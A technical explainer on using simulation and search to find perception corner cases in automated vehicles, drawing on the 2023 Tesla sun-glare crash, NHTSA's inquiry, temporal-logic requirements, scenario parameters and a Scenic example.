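# Finding perception corner cases by simulation and search, and how accurate the sensor models must be

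## What a perception corner case is and why simulation is used to find it

A perception system uses signals from cameras, lidars and radars to describe what objects surround a vehicle, where they are and how they move. The driving software plans from this description, so it will not brake for an object missing from it. Perception works well on most roads in most weather. The remaining failures often occur only when several conditions coincide, such as a low sun, a dusty windscreen and a stopped car about as bright as the road behind it. Engineers call such situations corner cases. A test fleet can drive for years without meeting a particular corner case, so engineers also look for them in simulation. They model the scene in software, compute what the sensors would output, and use a search program to vary the scene until perception fails. The reliability of the results depends on how accurately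 the simulation imitates the sensors. Most of this work concerns road vehicles, but aircraft that steer by camera have the same problem.

### A crash in low sun, and the inquiry that followed

Just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 in Arizona and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help with the traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. This is the police account reported in CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*; federal documents date the crash a day later. The police blamed the sun in the Tesla driver's eyes and did not charge the driver. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, glare had also caused the earlier collision, and the woman's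 daughter sued Tesla and the driver in a case that has since been settled on undisclosed terms.

The Tesla was using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise and that observes the road with cameras alone. Nearly all other developers of automated vehicles also use radar and laser sensors, according to *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into FSD in October 2024, when it had reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

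By March 2026 the count had reached nine incidents. The alleged defect is in FSD's degradation detector, which Tesla built when it began to drop radar in 2021. The detector should detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes under review the system failed to detect the condition impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla concluded that an update to the detector might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed in the cars.

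On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage from which it can seek a recall, but it has not found a defect. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA added six more recent incidents. In July it sent Tesla 24 requests. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks, among other things, for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Most answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to explain how it had reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after another Tesla crash on 13 October 2026, includes a chronology that lists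 no step in this inquiry after the March upgrade.

The police explanation and the regulator's suspicion both point to a low sun ahead, which can blind a person and a camera at the same moment. In a supervised system, the person is the camera's backup. NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation", but it is uncommon to drive into one of them with a stopped vehicle in the lane and someone on foot beside it.

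### From sensor signal to tracks

A camera measures how much light arrives from each direction, usually through colour filters. It captures fine detail but doesn't measure distance directly, so software must infer it. Most lidars send out short pulses of laser light and time the echo. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has travelled about 60 metres, so the surface that reflected it is about 30 metres away. Radar does something similar with radio waves a few millimetres long. It also directly measures how fast an object approaches or recedes, from the shift in the echo's frequency. Fog and rain affect it little, but it resolves direction coarsely.

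A car's lidar may, for example, have to detect a pedestrian in rain. Each raindrop that a laser pulse hits reflects a little light back. The pedestrian's coat reflects more, though perhaps not much more if it is dark and wet. The receiver converts the arriving light into a voltage that varies over time, and the electronics record a point with a distance, a direction and a strength wherever the voltage rises above a threshold. The points from one sweep form the detection list, which can have tens of thousands of entries. A few dozen of these may come from the pedestrian and some others from the rain.

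The next program, usually a neural network, finds groups of points that belong together and produces an object list. Each entry has a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" and usually a confidence score. A tracker then compares successive object lists, matches entries that refer to the same object and estimates that object's velocity. The car can use the resulting tracks for planning. Many trackers confirm a track only after several matching detections and delete it after several misses. This keeps the car from braking for a raindrop that is detected once, but it also delays braking for a faintly visible pedestrian.

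A camera system doesn't produce the first list, because its network detects objects directly from pixels. Some newer driving systems train one network to plan a path from images, so they produce an object list only as a by-product, if at all.

An error can enter at any of these steps, and later steps can rarely correct it. If the echo from the coat never crossed the threshold, the network has nothing to classify. If the network detected the pedestrian in only every second sweep, the tracker may still have started a track too late. A tester who looks only at the final tracks will see the same missing pedestrian in both cases, though the two errors need very different fixes.

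### What counts as a corner case

A corner case is a rare but physically possible situation, often a combination of ordinary conditions, in which the perception system violates its specification. A system that misses a pedestrian 300 metres away in dense fog has broken no reasonable requirement, but one that misses a pedestrian 20 metres away in drizzle has. Telling these cases apart requires a performance specification, which is a testable statement of what perception must report, how accurately, by when and under which conditions. When NHTSA requested detection distances in fog and glare, it was in effect requesting the numbers that such a specification would need.

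A perception corner case is different from a component fault and an adversarial perturbation. A component fault is a defect in a part, such as a cracked lens or a dead laser channel, whereas in a corner case every part works as designed. Dirt on a lens is a borderline case, but engineers mostly treat it as an environmental condition because the camera itself is sound. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker crafts to fool a network, such as a pattern of stickers on a stop sign or a faint pattern of altered pixels. A corner case must be able to arise from weather, light and traffic without anyone intending it. The search methods still overlap, because a program that looks for weather that causes perception failures can use much the same mathematics as one that looks for adversarial sticker patterns. Unless the search is restricted to plausible scenes, it will return images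 that could not occur on a real road.

The third idea is the out-of-distribution input, which is what machine-learning researchers call an input unlike the training data. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the data set, while whether a situation is a corner case depends on a requirement, so neither category contains the other. A network may correctly label a purple bus even if its training data included none. It may also miss a grey car in mist because the contrast is too low, even after training on thousands of similar examples.

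Safety engineers have a standard for failures without faults. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448 in 2022 under the title *Safety of the intended functionality*, as a companion to ISO 26262, which deals with components that malfunction. ISO 21448 describes a chain. A system has some insufficiency, either in its specification or in its performance, and this can lie dormant for years. A triggering condition, which is a condition in a scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction although no component is broken, then activates it. Harm follows if someone is in the way and nobody steps in. Applied to Arizona, and supposing NHTSA's concern is right, the insufficiency would be a camera system that loses contrast against a low sun without registering the loss, and the sun would be the triggering condition. (NHTSA's letter also speaks of "triggering conditions", but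 means whatever makes the degradation detector respond.)

The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers are to reduce the known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting where it may operate, and the unknown ones by discovering them. A search for corner cases looks for unknown hazardous scenarios, so developers have no list of them to start from.

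### Why the road shows so few of them

Suppose a car faces a low sun for one driving hour in a hundred, comes upon a stopped vehicle in its lane once in a thousand hours, and finds someone on foot beside that vehicle one time in ten. If these are independent, all three coincide about once in a million hours. At a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one such encounter in T hours is 1 − e^(−λT), which reaches 95% when λT is about 3, or after about three million hours. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day would need about ten years to cover that time, and would probably meet the situation only a few times.

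The assumption of independence is also wrong. In Arizona, glare caused the first collision, which put people on the carriageway. Because one dangerous condition can cause another, the true rate of the combination may be well above the product of the separate rates. Estimating the difference requires data on how often the conditions occur together.

A manufacturer with millions of customers' cars has far more exposure to rare situations than a test fleet does. Tesla has claimed that its global fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes, or some 200 million miles a day, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. NHTSA quotes the claim in its July letter and asks Tesla whether it is accurate. A fleet that drives this much must encounter a great many rare combinations, even if FSD does only part of the driving, but they are hard to notice.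 Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with the system engaged, and NHTSA believes that crashes may have gone unreported as a result. Near misses leave less evidence than crashes. A recording from a dazzled camera also does not show what the camera failed to see, and a car without other sensors has nothing to compare it with.

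Staging the scene on a test track is of limited help. Engineers can park a car and stand a dummy next to it, but the sun moves a quarter of a degree a minute, so they get only a few runs at one angle before the light changes. They will also have to repeat the runs for the next software version.

Simulation removes these obstacles and puts no one in danger. Engineers can lower the sun by one degree while keeping the dust, road and traffic the same, so they can tell which condition mattered. They can also rerun the same scene on every later software version. Because the simulator has the true position of every object, including those the simulated camera cannot make out, it can score each output of the perception system without a human labeller.

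The price is a second way of being wrong. A simulated failure that does not occur in reality is a false alarm: the program draws glare too strongly, say, or the network stumbles over some artificial texture that no real road has. A real failure that the simulation does not show is a case of false confidence. If the simulated lens produces no flare, a camera system that flare would defeat passes every test. (Both terms describe the test. A car that brakes for a shadow in the simulator and on the road has produced a false detection, and the simulation was right about it.)

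False confidence, where the simulation misses a real failure, is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, but they can check it by recreating the scene on a track or comparing it with recordings, whereas a missed failure leaves them nothing to check. Search produces false alarms more often than random testing would, because looking for the worst score also turns up the scenes where the simulator is least accurate. Engineers have to measure the gap between simulated and real results separately for each system.

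### The testing loop

Engineers first specify what perception must achieve. They then choose which features of the scene may vary, such as the sun's height, the rate of rainfall or the colour of a coat, and set a range for each. A search program picks one value from every range. The environment model uses these values to build the geometry, materials, light, weather and moving objects, and the sensor model computes what the camera, lidar or radar would output in that scene. The system under test, which may be the perception software or the whole driving system, processes that output as it would on the road. A scoring program compares the result with the specification and expresses the margin as a number, positive for a pass and negative for a violation. The search program uses this number to choose the next scene. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the engineers have a set of candidate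 failures, which they check against real recordings or track tests. If a failure is real, they change the driving system or restrict its use. Otherwise, they correct the models and start again.

The test in the middle of this cycle can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, engineers fix the inputs in advance. They might render a complete approach to a stopped car in low sun, feed the images to the perception software and count the frames in which the car is missing from the object list. This needs few resources, is easy to repeat and isolates perception from the rest of the system. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. If the approaching car brakes, its nose dips, the angle of the sun to the lens shifts and the stopped car grows more slowly in the image, so the simulator must compute new sensor data at every step.

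The choice between open-loop and closed-loop testing matters for the questions NHTSA has put to Tesla. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, and how much time passes between an alert and the handover to the driver. An engineer could measure the first of these open loop, by replaying a recorded approach. Whether the remaining time is enough to avoid a crash depends on whether the car slowed down when it entered the dust and on what the driver did after the alert, so it cannot be determined from a recording of one approach at one speed. A half-second miss that is harmless when the car is already braking can be fatal when it is not. Ranking perception errors by consequence therefore requires closed-loop runs, because open-loop scores rank them only by size.

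## Specifying what the perception system must do

The score that guides the search must fall as a scene becomes more dangerous. Perception engineers already use scores to compare neural networks on recorded data, but those scores average over thousands of images, most of them easy, and don't account for what the car does next.

### Why average scores do not show danger

The usual starting point is intersection over union (IoU), which measures how closely the box that the software draws around an object matches the object's true box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Mean average precision (mAP) builds on IoU by counting a detection as correct if its IoU with a real object exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Lowering the minimum confidence at which the software reports an object raises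 recall, the share of real objects it finds, but lowers precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall for one class of object, and mAP is the mean of these averages over all classes.

*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) tested driving software in simulation by adding realistic errors to true object lists, and described what scores such as recall and intersection over union (IoU) leave out. One omission is the timing of errors. If a lidar makes ten sweeps a second and the software misses a pedestrian in ten sweeps out of a hundred, recall is 90% whether the misses are scattered or consecutive, but at 25 m/s the car travels 25 m during ten consecutive misses. Another is the direction of an error. If the software places a 4.5 m long car half a metre too near or too far away, IoU is 0.8 in both cases. The first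 error makes the planner brake slightly early, while the second leaves it half a metre less room than it calculated. The scores also weight every object equally, although only a few matter to the driving at any moment, and they do not measure how the planner reacts.

Some metrics therefore weight each error by its consequences. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s might miss two objects: a pedestrian standing in its lane 70 m ahead, and a car parked 15 m away behind a crash barrier. A metric that weights misses by distance ranks the parked car as the worse miss. Weighting by time to collision correctly ranks the pedestrian as worse, because the pedestrian is 2.8 seconds away and the parked car is not in the path. But time to collision does not account for the moving car's planned motion. If the planner was already stopping for a red light 60 m ahead, missing the pedestrian makes no difference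 yet.

A planner-based metric can capture this. Engineers run the planner once on the true object list and once on the perceived one, then measure how far the two plans diverge. This comes closer to measuring how perception errors affect driving, though a large divergence can be harmless, such as a wide swerve around a false detection on an empty road, and a small one can be fatal. The result also applies only to the planner tested. Piazzoni and colleagues accept that better metrics could account for timing, direction and relevance, but argue that none will work for every planner, because driving styles differ in what they need from perception. They propose testing perception errors and the planner together.

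### A requirement derived from stopping distance

A specification can also start from the harm that the car must avoid. Take the lidar that has to detect a pedestrian in rain, and assume that the car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing still in its lane. The tracker needs 0.5 s to confirm a track, during which the car covers 12.5 m. The brakes need another 0.5 s to take effect, which adds 12.5 m. The car then slows at 6 m/s², and its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

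required distance = 25 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 25² / (2 × 6) = 25 + 52.1 = 77.1 m

The lidar software must therefore detect the pedestrian from at least 77.1 m away. This distance is calculated from inputs assumed for illustration and includes no safety margin, so a car that detects the pedestrian at 77.1 m would stop exactly where the pedestrian is standing.

The robustness value is the first-detection distance minus 77.1 m. A first detection at 90 m gives +12.9 m, and one at 67.1 m gives −10 m. Here, a negative value corresponds to an impact speed. A car that begins braking 10 m too late reaches the pedestrian at √(2 × 6 × 10), or about 11 m/s (39 km/h), and one that begins 1 m too late does so at 3.5 m/s. The search program can look for the combination of rain, clothing and position that minimizes the robustness value. The same 77.1 m later determines how accurate the lidar model has to be.

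To be a usable specification, this distance also needs a stated operational design domain and a limit on false detections. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Without a limit on false detections, software could meet the 77.1 m requirement by reporting a pedestrian in every sweep, which would make the car undriveable.

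A first detection can also mislead. Suppose the software detects the pedestrian at 85 m, misses the next three sweeps, then detects them in every sweep from 75 m onwards. The robustness value is +7.9 m. But if the tracker needs half a second of unbroken detections, that half-second starts at 75 m, so the real margin is −2.1 m and the car hits the pedestrian at about 5 m/s. The specification should count a first detection only if it begins a run long enough to confirm the track.

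Sequence matters for classification too. In the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software kept reclassifying her as a different kind of object. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* that the vehicle could not predict her path as a result. A score computed one frame at a time does not account for these changes.

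### Requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". Control engineers have long used one version, Signal Temporal Logic, for quantities such as speed or the gap to the car in front. It suits a fixed set of signals, but the number of objects a perception system reports changes from frame to frame.

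Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which dates from 2018, was designed for such output. Its simplest statements concern an object's data, such as its class C or its confidence P. The expression ∀id@x means "for every object in frame x", and ∃id@x means "there is an object in frame x". Writing "x." before a formula stores the current frame number under the name x, so that a later part of the formula can refer back to it. The poster *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* gives an example, in which G stands for "always":

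G ( x. ∀id@x ( C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7 → G ( y. x ≤ y ≤ x + 5 → C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6 ) ) )

In words, if the software reports an object as a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, then in that frame and the next five it must still report the same object as a cyclist, with a confidence above 0.6.

Each formula has a robustness value as well as a true or false answer. Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent on TQTL, calls this a quality value. The value is above zero if the data satisfy the formula, and zero or below if they do not. A comparison such as P > 0.6 contributes its margin, so a confidence of 0.75 gives +0.15. A class check has no margin, so it contributes plus infinity if the class is right and minus infinity if it is wrong. "Not" reverses the sign. "And", "for every" and "always"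 take the smallest of the values they combine, while "or", "there is" and "eventually" take the largest. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of −A and B.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues print a detection network's output for six consecutive frames from KITTI, a public collection of recorded street scenes. A cyclist in these frames is a good test of the formula.

| Frame | Reported class | Confidence | Value of "cyclist, above 0.6" |
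|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 1 | cyclist | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.65 | −∞ |
| 3 | cyclist | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.80 | −∞ |
| 5 | cyclist | 0.62 | +0.02 |

The confidence in "cyclist" exceeds 0.7 only in frame 0, by 0.05, so only that frame triggers the requirement. The smallest value over the six frames is −∞. The value of the "if ... then" is the larger of −0.05 and −∞, which is −0.05. Every other frame and object gives a positive value, so the robustness value of the whole formula is −0.05.

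That looks like a small violation, given that the software twice mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian. The value measures the smallest change that would repair the violation, which here is lowering the first confidence from 0.75 to 0.70 so that the requirement never applies. A search that minimised this value would look for cyclists whom the software recognises more confidently at the start, which is not what the engineers wanted. A relaxed version of the requirement on the same poster also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. It allows both changes of class, and the value becomes −0.03, the shortfall in frame 1. This value is more useful, but the relaxed formula compares pixels with confidences whenever it takes a minimum. Engineers have to scale these quantities first, or the one with the larger numbers will dominate the search.

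TQTL can't describe how objects overlap or whether one hides another. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which Hekmatnejad and colleagues introduced, treats each box as a region of space and adds intersections, unions and areas. An STPL specification can require that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point, or that a new object still exist in the next two frames. Some of these checks need no knowledge of the true scene, and they exposed inconsistent labels in public driving data. Checking an arbitrary STPL formula can take impractically long, but formulas in a restricted part of the language can be checked in reasonable time.

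An STPL formula evaluates only to true or false, which gives a search no direction, but engineers can often recover a margin from the quantities inside the formula. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that checks perception output while the system runs. One check requires an object's box to overlap its own box in the previous frame by at least 30%. In the KITTI frames, the number 3 moves from a pedestrian near the middle of the first image to a different pedestrian further right in the second. The two boxes do not overlap, so the margin is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and the check detects the identity swap as a jump in the object's position. With ten objects in view, such checks took less than a millisecond per frame.

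However, consistency checks cannot catch software that never detects the pedestrian. Such software satisfies all of these formulas because it has no box to move and no class to change. In simulation, engineers can also require that every pedestrian within 77.1 m has a matching detection.

### Human performance as the standard

Stopping distance gives a numerical requirement for a car approaching a pedestrian, but it is little help in deciding how much fog or frost an image can contain before the system may be excused for not recognising what is in it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes basing that limit on human judgement. If a change to an image does not affect people's judgement, it should not affect the software's either.

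To test this, Hu and colleagues needed a measure of how much an image had changed. Their measure is 0 when people cannot see the change or when it improves the picture, and approaches 1 as the picture loses its visual information. They altered photographs in eight ways, including blur, brightness and artificial frost, and recruited about 2,000 people online. Each participant saw an image for a fifth of a second and chose "car" or "not car". The researchers then looked for the amount of change at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals, which was 0.84 for frost.

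The resulting requirement is that the software be at least as accurate on frosted images, up to a change of 0.84, as on the originals. A second requirement is that the software give the same answer as it did on the original image, right or wrong, so checking it needs no human labels. Its limit for frost is 0.91. The team tested 13 image-classification networks of the time, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls were often small. For example, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 99.57% on the originals to 99.07% with frost, a robustness value of −0.005. Hu and colleagues were not surprised by the failures, because the networks had not been trained on changes of this size.

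This has several weaknesses as a safety requirement. It compares the software with itself, so a poor network can pass if it does equally badly on both sets of images. In the paper's example, a network that labels one picture in three correctly before and after a change in brightness meets the accuracy requirement. The thresholds are also specific to one kind of image. On a collection of much smaller pictures, the frost limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Finally, the task in the experiment was to sort pictures into two classes, which is easier than finding a pedestrian at 77.1 m.

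Another objection to basing requirements on human sight is that people sometimes can't see hazards. In the 2023 Tesla crash on Interstate 17, the police blamed the sun in the driver's eyes, so such a requirement might have allowed the camera system to fail in the same conditions. Human sight works better as a minimum standard for cameras, alongside requirements derived from the car's speed and brakes. It hardly applies to lidar and radar, because people can't see what those sensors measure.

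### When an object counts as visible

The 77.1 m requirement assumes an open road. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 40 m ahead, no sensor on the car can meet the requirement. Even with perfect perception, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 21 m/s because it was going too fast. The specification therefore needs a visibility condition that defines when the perception system becomes responsible for an object.

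Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, built such conditions into a simulator by modelling when another road user is visible to each sensor. One example requirement is that perception must classify the road user correctly within one second of its becoming visible to the lidar. That is a generous allowance at 25 m/s, because the car travels 25 m in that time, as much as the 77.1 m calculation allows for the tracker and the brake delay together.

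Engineers still have to decide what "visible" means. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ask whether an image classifier should recognise every object within lidar range or every object above a certain size in pixels. A pixel threshold is easy to compute and reasonable for a camera, since an object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance. The equivalent threshold for lidar, a minimum number of points, would make the search discard corner cases in rain, because fewer points return from the pedestrian's wet coat and the pedestrian stops counting as visible just when the lidar begins to fail.

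A geometric definition avoids this. The pedestrian counts as visible once a large enough part of the body has a clear straight line to the sensor, ignoring rain and fog. The simulator can compute that part exactly from the scene geometry. Rain too heavy for any lidar then belongs in the operational design domain, where the developer has to declare it openly. Some leniency is still sensible at the edges of an image. Balakrishnan and colleagues excluded objects near the margins from one of their consistency checks because such objects leave the picture naturally and would cause false alarms.

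### Setting requirements before the planner exists

The 77.1 m requirement depends on braking and delays that perception does not control. If the planner brakes at a gentler 3 m/s², the pedestrian must enter the object list at 129.2 m. If it slows to 20 m/s in rain and then brakes at 6 m/s², 53.3 m is enough. A first detection at 70 m violates the requirement under the original assumptions, falls much further short with the gentler braking, and passes comfortably at the lower speed. This illustrates the argument by Piazzoni and colleagues that evaluating perception without its planner is shortsighted.

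A perception supplier has to start work before the planner is finished, so the requirement usually states its assumptions about the car: perception guarantees a first detection at 77.1 m, provided that the car travels at no more than 25 m/s, begins to brake within the stated delay and reaches a deceleration of 6 m/s². For this reason, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that vehicle manufacturers and suppliers use formal specifications as a common language. If the planner changes, the engineers recalculate the distance and score the stored detections again. They need new simulations only where the change alters what the sensors measure.

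This works for stopping in front of a pedestrian, where the planner has one sensible response. At a busy junction the planner may creep forward, wait or change lanes, and a distance that is safe for one choice can be useless for another, so engineers have to test the whole driving system. Tuncali and colleagues also warn that a closed-loop system can tolerate errors, so a perception failure may not cause a driving failure. Their method scores component and system requirements in the same simulation and searches for runs in which violating a component requirement leads to violating a system requirement.

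In the pedestrian example, the system-level score can be the gap left when the car stops. If the car brakes exactly as assumed, this gap equals the perception score. A first detection at 90 m, for example, gives 12.9 m for both. If the two scores differ, the car did not brake as assumed. A perception score of −10 m with a positive gap may mean that the car had already slowed down for the rain, while a positive perception score with a collision points to the planner or the brakes. For a network that steers directly from images and produces no object list, only the gap is available, so engineers cannot locate the error by comparing the two scores.

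## Choosing the scenario parameters and keeping them realistic

Before a search program can look for the lowest robustness value, engineers must decide which features of the scene it may change, and how far. They usually start from a description in words, such as "a car drives towards a pedestrian in rain". A logical scenario turns this description into parameters, each with a range, such as a rain rate between 0 and 20 mm/h. A concrete scenario fixes one value from every range, so the simulator can run it. A logical scenario may also include probability distributions, which give the likelihood of each value (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*).

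Each parameter is one dimension of the search space, and each concrete scenario is a point in it. The search can't find a failure that depends on a feature the engineers left out or on a value outside a parameter's range.

### Parameters that matter to a sensor

Tests of driving decisions mostly vary how things move. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) includes an example in which another car cuts in from the right. The example varies the speeds of the two cars, the time to collision, the duration of the lane change and the other car's acceleration. With the step sizes given, these five ranges produce 10 × 10 × 3 × 5 × 19 = 28,500 concrete scenarios. The framework's pedestrian scenarios for testing decisions also have five parameters (two speeds, two distances and a walking direction), none of which describes the pedestrian's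 clothing.

Testing whether a lidar detects a pedestrian in rain requires a value for how much laser light a wet coat reflects. For cameras, the association lists hair colour, the pattern of clothes and bags, similarity to the background, transparent umbrellas, torches, posture and whether the pedestrian is a child. Perception tests also need the sun's angle, the wetness of the road, the size of the raindrops, dirt on the sensor and whatever stands between the sensor and the pedestrian.

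Researchers were slow to include environmental parameters such as weather and light. Zhong and colleagues sort scenario parameters into five layers: the road, its signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and the environment. Of the 22 test methods from 2016 to 2020 in their survey, only four vary anything in the environment layer. No layer describes the sensor, so a dusty windscreen doesn't clearly belong in any of them.

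### Working from causes to parameters

The Japanese approach starts from how each sensor works and what can disturb it, because a list of every kind of weather and object would never end. METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), a notice from Japan's economy ministry, announced ISO 34502, an international standard that Japan had formulated. The standard covers limited-access highways, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. The manufacturers' framework, which Nakamura (2024) presents alongside the standard, details the method for each sensor and also covers ordinary roads.

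In this framework, a perception disturbance is anything that prevents a sensor from perceiving its surroundings correctly. Its causes can lie in the vehicle and its sensors, in the surroundings, or in the object to be recognised. The framework breaks each of these down into properties that a sensor responds to, such as colour, shape and material. "Rain" is too vague, because rain can weaken a signal, add false echoes or leave water on the sensor.

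For each sensor, the association makes a table with causes in rows and physical mechanisms in columns, and rates the impact of each combination as small, medium or great. Lidar and radar mechanisms either alter the signal from the target or add something that competes with it. Causes in the same column disturb the sensor in the same way, so in principle engineers can test the one that is easiest to reproduce in place of the others, provided its range is at least as severe as anything in the operational design domain.

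Rain weakens the lidar echo from a pedestrian because drops absorb and scatter part of the pulse on its way there and back. A dark coat also weakens the echo. A film of dirt on the sensor could reproduce the signal loss from rain, but not the echoes that raindrops send back. The test therefore needs parameters for rain rate, drop size and the coat's reflectance.

A metal manhole cover can send a strong echo back to the radar, which competes with the weaker echo from a pedestrian standing near it. Neither is moving, so the radar can't tell them apart by speed. It may miss the pedestrian or report an obstacle where there is only a cover. The association rates the impact of manhole covers and metal road joints as great, of asphalt joints as medium and of plain asphalt as small. Engineers would vary the cover's reflectivity and its distance from the pedestrian as scenario parameters.

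The late afternoon sun can be brighter than a camera can record. In the image, the sky and the shining road turn white and the shaded side of a stopped car turns black, leaving little contrast for the software to use. The framework rates this backlight as only medium, but it gives a high rating to reflections inside the lens from a very bright source and to the reflection of the dashboard in the windscreen. A test that varied the sun's height but left out the lens and the windscreen would omit these more serious effects.

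These ratings are coarse, and the knowledge behind them has gaps. In the lidar matrix, the entries for a frozen road are question marks. A small or missing rating is therefore weak evidence that engineers can leave a cause out.

The ranges come from laws and regulations, and from statistics on quantities such as rainfall, brightness and the height of the sun. As an example of a legal limit, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association gives a road that closes when visibility falls below 50 m. Staying within a legal limit doesn't guarantee that the task is possible. A fog range that ends at 50 m includes fogs in which nobody could see the pedestrian from the required 77.1 m, where the car can meet its specification only by driving more slowly than 25 m/s.

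### Distributions, dependence and physical limits

If engineers only want to know whether a failure exists, a range for each parameter may be enough. To estimate how often the failure would occur, or to keep most simulated scenes plausible, they need a joint probability distribution over the parameters. Multiplying the separate distributions gives the correct joint distribution only if the parameters are independent, and weather parameters seldom are.

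Suppose that it rains for 5% of driving hours and that the road is wet for 10% of them, because it takes time to dry. If a program draws the two separately, it rains on a dry road in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of scenes. That is nine tenths of all the rainy scenes, and apart from the first moments of a shower none of them could happen. The program should draw the rain first and then draw the wetness from a distribution that depends on the rain:

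p(rain, wetness) = p(rain) × p(wetness | rain)

Drop size also depends on rain rate. In a formula that Marshall and Palmer published in 1948, the mean diameter grows with the rain rate to the power 0.21, from about 0.34 mm at 5 mm/h to 0.46 mm at 20 mm/h. People also put on raincoats and open umbrellas when it rains.

Other quantities are completely determined by the rest of the scenario. The sun's position depends on the place, date and time, so a program should sample those and calculate the position from them. The sun's position then determines the shadows, and sampling the two separately would produce physically impossible scenes. When the sun is 5° above the horizon, for example, a person 1.7 m tall casts a shadow 19 m long. Whether the sun shines straight into the lens also depends on the direction of the road, which comes from the map.

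Hard constraints should rule out impossible combinations, such as two cars occupying the same space, regardless of the parameter distributions. Engineers should use these constraints only for true impossibilities. Bright sun during heavy rain is unusual, but it happens when a shower passes in front of a low sun, and the glare off the wet road makes it a promising corner case that a constraint should not exclude.

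The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association draws on roadside monitoring, recorded drives, accident databases and maps for traffic parameters. These sources are less useful for perception parameters. The association points out that public driving data consist mainly of images and trajectories, and often don't show what caused a perception error. Weather stations record rainfall, and a laboratory can measure how much laser light a coat reflects. It is harder to find out how much dirt collects on a sensor in a winter of ordinary use, so the distribution engineers assume for it may be little more than a guess. They can vary that distribution and see whether their conclusions change.

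### A scenario written in Scenic

In 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced Scenic, a programming language for describing distributions over scenes. This short program describes the pedestrian in rain and adds a parked van. Its distributions are assumptions for illustration.

```
param map = localPath('highway.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

rain = Range(0, 20)                            # mm per hour
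param rain_rate = rain
param water_film = rain * Range(0.02, 0.06)    # mm on the road
coat = TruncatedNormal(0.3, 0.15, 0.05, 0.8)   # reflectance when dry

ego = new Car with speed 25, with visibleDistance 200
walker = new Pedestrian following roadDirection from ego for 150,
    with regionContainedIn road,
    with reflectance coat * (1 - 0.02 * rain)
spot = new OrientedPoint following roadDirection from ego for Range(30, 120)
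van = new Car right of spot by Range(1.5, 3),
    with width 2, with length 6, with height 2.5,
    with regionContainedIn None
require ego can see walker
```

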